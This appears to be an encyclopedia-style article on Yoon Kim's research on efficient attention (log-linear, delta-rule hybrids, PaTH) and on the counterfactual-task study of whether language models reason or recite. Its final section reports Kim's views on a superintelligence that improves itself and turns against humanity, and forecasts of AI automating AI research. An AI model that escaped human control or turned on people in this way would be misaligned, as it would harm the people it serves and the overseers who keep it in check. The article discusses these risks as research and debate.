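### Log-linear attention

All these designs squeeze the whole past into one matrix, however long the text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Linear Attention*, a paper Kim co-wrote, let the number of matrices grow slowly. The most recent tokens get small groups of their own, and older tokens share larger ones. Fifteen earlier tokens, for example, fall into groups of 8, 4, 2 and 1, with the largest group furthest back. Each group has its own memory matrix, and the output is a weighted sum of what they return:

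$$o_t = \sum_{\ell} \lambda_t^{(\ell)}\, S_t^{(\ell)} q_t$$

The model computes the weights λ from the current token. If the weights were all equal, the model would reduce to ordinary linear attention. A text of a thousand tokens needs about 10 matrices, and one of a million needs about 20. Training compute grows slightly faster than the length of the text, in proportion to *T* log *T* for *T* tokens.

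Guo and colleagues applied the idea to Gated DeltaNet and to Mamba-2, a successor of Mamba with a single content-dependent decay factor. The models had roughly 800 million parameters. Perplexity fell from 21.73 to 21.45 for Gated DeltaNet and from 22.44 to 22.11 for Mamba-2. In a test where the model must retrieve one of several labeled items hidden in a text of 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's score rose from 23.0% to 49.4%. At 16,000 tokens, its score rose only from 5.2% to 10.2%, while a transformer of similar size scored 75.2%.

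Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant gap to transformers remains. Their resources allowed only one run per model, and they did not try other ways to compute λ. Since then, *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) has computed λ with a small neural network, and *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) has added a second set of groups anchored at the start of the text.

### Hybrids and released models

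A simpler answer to the memory problem is to keep some standard attention. In the 2024 experiments, replacing two DeltaNet layers with standard attention raised the SWDE score from 49.5 to 71.0, above the pure transformer's 66.6. Most layers then need little computation, and a few can still look up any earlier token exactly. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a speech generator, built from a Qwen model, in which the standard attention layers can retrieve the sound of a voice from a reference clip or a line far back in a script.

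Some hybrids use sliding-window attention instead, which covers only the most recent tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this keeps memory use constant however long the text gets. The drawback shows in the table above, where the sliding-window hybrid scored only 53.3 on SWDE.

Two major families of open-weight models now use delta-rule layers, always in hybrids. The first large test was Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025 with Gated DeltaNet layers. According to Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, it did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B. It had also trained on less than half as many tokens, so the result said little about the design. Qwen kept the design for Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Model cards from Qwen and Kimi list these layers:

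| Model | Parameters | Delta-rule layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in November. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026), K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 delta-rule layers. The other 24 layers switched to sparse attention, which looks up only selected tokens.

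K3 shows that delta-rule layers can work in a model close to the frontier. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it tested. Kimi reports that K3 makes about 2.5 times better use of computing power than Kimi K2, but it credits several changes together, so it is less clear how much the delta rule contributed. The design also complicates prefix caching, in which a server reuses earlier work when requests begin with the same text, so Moonshot had to write new software for it.

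Other developers instead chose Mamba-2, which has decay but no delta rule. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Nemotron-H and Zamba2 as hybrids built on it. There is some evidence that the delta rule's advantage is largest in small models. In *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026), Gated DeltaNet beat standard attention by 2.79 points of perplexity at a width of 128 numbers per token. The lead shrank as the models got wider, and at 1,024 standard attention was ahead by 0.10. These were all tiny models, however, and the test did not measure the savings on long texts that are the main reason to use such layers.

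Kim contributed indirectly but substantially to this adoption. The released models use Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which others developed, but training Gated DeltaNet efficiently depends on the 2024 parallel algorithm.

### PaTH attention

Making attention cheaper does not fix the position encodings in the standard layers that remain. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends only on the distance between two tokens. *PaTH Attention* (2025), by Yang, Kim and others, makes the transformation depend on every token in between. The weight that token *i* gives to an earlier token *j* is

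$$a_{i,j} \propto \exp\Big(k_j^\top \Big(\prod_{s=j+1}^{i} H_s\Big)\, q_i\Big), \qquad H_s = I - \beta_s w_s w_s^\top$$

The model computes *w*, a vector of length 1, and β, a number between 0 and 2, from token *s*. RoPE fits the same formula if every *H* is the same fixed rotation. In PaTH, each *H* has the form that the delta rule uses to update its memory, but it acts on the match between query and key, and PaTH keeps the softmax.

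Suppose a ball is under the left of two cups, with the key (1, 0) for "left" and the query (0, 1) for "right". If the word "swap" produces *w* = (1, −1)/√2 and a β close to 2, then *H* almost exactly swaps the key's two numbers. After one swap the key matches the query for "right", and after two it matches the query for "left" again. A word such as "wait" can have a β near 0 and change almost nothing. RoPE applies the same rotation for "swap" and "wait".

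Standard transformers with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can handle. The paper also proves that a single PaTH layer can solve a problem outside this class, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it.

Experiments on small tasks support this. In one, the model reads instructions to write, read or ignore a bit and must report the bit written last. When 98% of the instructions were "ignore", a one-layer RoPE model was wrong 40.3% of the time and a PaTH model 0.0001%. PaTH also needed fewer layers than the other models tested to track a series of rearrangements of five objects.

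The language models in the paper had 760 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, in passages of 4,096. One rival was the Forgetting Transformer (FoX), which lowers the weight of older tokens by an amount that depends on the text. PaTH-FoX combines the two. RULER tests retrieval and variable tracking in long texts, and the phone book task asks for one entry from a long list:

| Method | Perplexity | Average accuracy | RULER, 4K tokens | RULER, 16K tokens | Phone book, 4K tokens |
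|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 19.01 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 0.0 | 15.6 |
| FoX | 18.33 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 4.9 | 38.5 |
| PaTH | 18.03 | 54.2 | 44.6 | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| PaTH-FoX | 17.35 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 22.6 | 93.8 |

The 4K columns are the fairer comparison, because plain RoPE fails beyond its training length and developers have methods to extend it. PaTH is also ahead at 4K, but on the phone book task most of the gain comes from combining it with forgetting.

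PaTH's computation still grows with the square of the text's length, and it runs somewhat slower than RoPE. Training can also become unstable in the low-precision arithmetic that large models use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead has no explicit position encoding, according to Raschka. Its delta-rule layers process the text in order, which can supply information about position.

Existing models can switch to PaTH with further training, but the results are mixed. An early checkpoint of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, scored 25.6% on a programming test after conversion and more training on mathematics and code, compared with 23.1% for the same model with RoPE. Converting the finished Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without that extra training raised its score on a set of theorem-based questions from 18.1% to 21.9% but lowered its programming score from 82.3% to 77.4%. The paper suggests that conversion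 may work better before a model has finished training.

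## Whether language models reason, and Kim's views on AI risk

A high test score doesn't show how a language model got its answers. A model that adds 27 and 62 correctly may have learned addition in general, or only the kind of addition most common in its training text. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish between these possibilities by changing the rules of tasks that models already did well. Kim is the last of the paper's nine authors. A conference version followed in June 2024.

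### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one rule changed. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The procedure is the same, except that a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. In base 9, 7 + 2 therefore gives 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 in the next column does the same.

Wu and colleagues write a model's answer as

$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y}\; P\big(y \mid \mathrm{prompt}_f(f, x),\, \mathrm{prompt}_w(w)\big)$$

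where *f* is the task (addition), *x* the input (27 and 62) and *w* the conditions (base 9). The answer is the text *y* that the model finds most probable given a prompt that describes all three. The experiment holds *f* fixed and changes *w*. A model with a general method for *f* should score about the same either way, provided that the two versions are equally hard.

A low score could also mean that the model missed the instruction, so each task has a comprehension check, an easier question that depends on the same changed rule. For base 9, the model has to give the number that follows a given one, so after 8 it should answer 10.

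The table gives GPT-4's results in percent, with a range where the study included several changes. The prompts included an instruction to think step by step, except in program writing.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90.0–100 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
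| Writing Python programs | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 78.1 |
| Finding subject and verb | Different word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects | Compass directions moved | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing objects with code | Flipped or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87.0–99.0 |
| Guitar chords | Strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
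| Naming a note in a melody | Different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| The card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse under every changed rule. The deduction scores come from only 81 problems and the word-order scores from only 100 sentences, so the drop of 6 to 10 points for word order could be partly chance. The addition scores don't have this problem because they come from 1,000 sums per base.

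The study also covered GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Their results in base 9 were far worse. Claude, for instance, got 98.7% of sums right in base 10 and 0.9% in base 9. But it failed more than half of the base-9 comprehension checks, so it may not have interpreted the rule correctly. GPT-4 is the better test case because it usually passed these checks.

### What the drop shows

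The drops are strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar conditions, and the pattern across variants also supports this. When GPT-4 answered without writing out steps, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best on "drop D", which many guitarists use. Swapping north and south hurt its performance less than any other change to the compass. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the vertical axis points down in some plotting software.

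GPT-4 got 38.6% of two-digit sums in base 9 right, far more than it could have by guessing. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it reached 88.4%, and in base 8 it reached 99.9%. Some of its ability to add must have carried over, so the results don't show that the models only looked up stored answers. Chess is the clearest exception, since half the openings were legal and a score of 53.6% is barely better than chance.

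The results on longer sums are also evidence against simple lookup. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. There are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for the model to have seen most of them. Wu and colleagues treat the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, but a working procedure specific to base 10 seems more likely. That explanation also fits their broader conclusion that models often use "narrow, non-transferable procedures".

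The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because the two versions of a task are not always equally hard. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it. These differences make the models look worse than they are. Other flaws make them look better. The training text probably included some of the changed conditions, and in the deduction task a model could solve the familiar problem by swapping the odd words back for the original ones.

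People also make mistakes when the rules change. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do worse under a time limit but could succeed with enough time to reason and revise. This is plausible, but they did not test any people, so the study cannot show that the models' performance drops more than a person's would. They also concede that it is debatable whether their prompts gave the models enough room to work through the problems. This objection is stronger now than in 2023, because later models can use thousands of tokens to work on a problem before they answer.

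### The paper and its headlines

Press coverage was less careful. The Decoder's headline was *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, and Heise's was *AI models learn by heart and do not reason*. The first implies a proportion that Wu and colleagues did not measure, since a fall from 98% to 39% does not mean that 60% of GPT-4's skill was memory. The second contradicts their results, which they describe as a mixture of reasoning and reciting. They write that the two are not a dichotomy and can coexist on a continuum. They also found that models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones, and they conclude that ordinary tests are still useful.

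MIT News also went further than the paper. Its July 2024 article, *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*, attributed much of the models' performance on standard tasks to overfitting or direct memorization, where the paper says "at least in part". Hao Peng, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who was not an author, told MIT News that the models' ability to solve unseen tasks is "perhaps far more limited than anticipated by many".

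### Tests on newer models

All four models have long been superseded. Later studies have applied similar tests to newer models but used different tasks, so the gaps in those studies are not directly comparable with those in the table.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) is the closest in design. It puts the same questions to a model twice, once with an original database and once with altered values. GPT-5.4-Mini scored no lower with the altered values on questions that only required reading one cell. On questions that combined several tables or needed longer reasoning, its score fell by 10.1 points at the middle level of difficulty and 18.9 at the highest. Stronger models followed long chains of reasoning better, but the gap did not disappear.

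Two studies from October 2025 found larger effects in smaller models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* tested models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When a problem stated a rule that contradicted known facts, the score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. *MatheMagic* changed the rules of arithmetic and counted how often a model's answer would have been right under the ordinary rules. Models often used ordinary arithmetic anyway, and the weaker ones did so even after many examples of the new rules. Such answers are more direct evidence of habit than a low score, which can have many causes.

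In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested arithmetic in different number bases, giving eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, with numbers of up to ten digits, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so this difference reflects both the operation and the base. A cleaner result comes from three-digit addition in base 7, where the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 8% of the time on the first attempt but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, so it could carry out the unfamiliar procedure, but not reliably.

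Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, varied how familiar the positions were while keeping the rules the same. They used 500 positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 reached by random legal moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all played worse as positions became less familiar. In the least familiar ones, models with little or no reasoning played no better than a program that picks legal moves at random. The models also proposed more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. Random positions might be harder to play well, but that would not explain the illegal moves, because the rules for legal moves are the same in every position. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5, though each additional token improved its play less in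 unfamiliar positions. The study ran Claude and Gemini only at their lowest reasoning settings, so its results are limited evidence of how well they can play.

Some benchmarks use "counterfactual" in another sense, for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change to a program, but scored less than half when it first had to work out a hidden value from what the program had done. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other models open-ended "what if" questions, and all six were far from perfect. Neither benchmark measures dependence on familiar rules the way the 2023 study did.

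Mathematical results from autumn 2026 rule out the strongest version of the memorization claim. In October, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's AI refuted a central conjecture of theoretical computer science with a machine-checked proof, which it could not have memorized because nobody had written it before. Such results show what the best models can do on a hard problem, but they don't measure how often those models make mistakes when someone changes a familiar rule.

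### Shared representations and learning at test time

Two later papers from Kim's circle are relevant to how a skill might transfer. Wu's *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models share representations of meaning across languages. If this is right, what a model learns in one language could be available in another. But the hypothesis is about representations, and a model could have a shared representation of numbers and still add badly in base 9.

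The other paper, *The surprising effectiveness of test-time training for few-shot learning* (2025), is one of the selected publications on Kim's MIT-IBM lab profile. Its first author, Ekin Akyürek, and last author, Jacob Andreas, also worked on the 2023 study. A model ordinarily reads the examples in a prompt without changing its parameters, but with test-time training it updates its parameters by briefly training on them before it answers. This is a practical response to the weakness that the counterfactual tasks exposed. If a model's habits come from its training, a little more training on the new rule may override them.

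### Kim on the benefits of AI and access to it

Kim discussed the wider consequences of AI in the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast of September 11, 2023. He was less certain about the technology's foundations than about its usefulness. He asked whether transformers are enough, and whether predicting the next word is enough to produce intelligence. His answer to the second question was "Maybe, maybe not," though he saw a philosophical case that it might be, since anyone who could perfectly predict the next state of every particle would in a sense have solved physics.

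Kim considered language models a net good and thought that as many people as possible should therefore have access to them. He gave this as the reason for his work on efficiency, since wider access requires models that cost less to train and run.

Kim's main example was legal advice. Most people cannot afford a lawyer. A model would make mistakes, but it could narrow the gap between those who can pay and those who cannot. He therefore wanted people to consider the ethics of withholding the technology as well as releasing it. The argument depends on how bad the mistakes are, because wrong advice can leave someone worse off than no advice, and people without a lawyer are the least able to notice an error.

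Kim said that every use of language models needs careful vetting and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. He called health advice "especially premature" and thought companies were right to be cautious where the stakes are high. He also noticed a lot of excitement among startups with no clear application in mind, though he did not want to discourage investment in them.

Kim expected that models would soon write the first draft of a program and that software engineers would check and improve it. He also thought that people with a background in fashion or art would be able to build their own applications without paying a developer.

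### Concentrated power, misuse and superintelligence

The podcast's host read Kim a passage from *Time* in which Judy Estrin, a former chief technology officer of Cisco, wrote that a few "tech titans" were designing everyone's future. Kim said he was "certainly worried" that language models could concentrate power further, which he saw as contrary to democracy. But he thought the same was true of search engines and smartphones, and did not want people to treat language models as a special case.

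Cheaper models address only part of this worry. They let more people use AI and help universities and small companies build it, but the richest companies can still spend the savings on even larger models.

Kim also acknowledged that wider access has risks. He described language models as a "multiplier of risks" that could make it easier for malicious people to build bombs or break into computer systems. He said that letting models act through tools such as robots increases both the benefits and the risks. He did not say how to weigh broad access against the risk of misuse, a conflict that is greatest for models anyone can download.

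Kim rejected comparisons between the risks of AI and nuclear war, saying "I just don't see it." He described a scenario in which a superintelligence keeps improving itself and decides that humanity is not helpful. Such scenarios seemed "very, very far fetched" to him, and he thought they distracted from the real risks. He also said that people should stay humble about what the risks might be.

The scenario has two parts, AI that improves itself and AI that turns against people, and the evidence on the first has changed much more since 2023 than the evidence on the second. AI now contributes to AI research in ordinary ways. Liu and colleagues, for instance, state that they used generative AI to help develop and check the mathematical derivations in their paper on reasoning models. Forecasters disagree about how far this will go. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures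 Project expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

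Even Erdil's figure is too high for rapid self-improvement to be called "very, very far fetched" today. Neither forecast implies that the resulting AI would turn on humanity, which depends on its goals and on whether humans can control it. Kim gave his opinion before any of this evidence existed, so it may not be his view in 2026.

A year after the podcast, Kim discussed another concern in WIRED, whether people need to know how a model reaches its decisions. Kim was responding to OpenAI's release of o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Strawberry" model with better reasoning* (2024), OpenAI said that this approach made the model easier to explain. The 2023 study gives some reason to doubt this. When Wu and colleagues told PaLM-2 to think step by step, its score on base-10 addition fell from 98.7% to 82.2%, so the steps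 it wrote down were probably not how it had been getting the answers.
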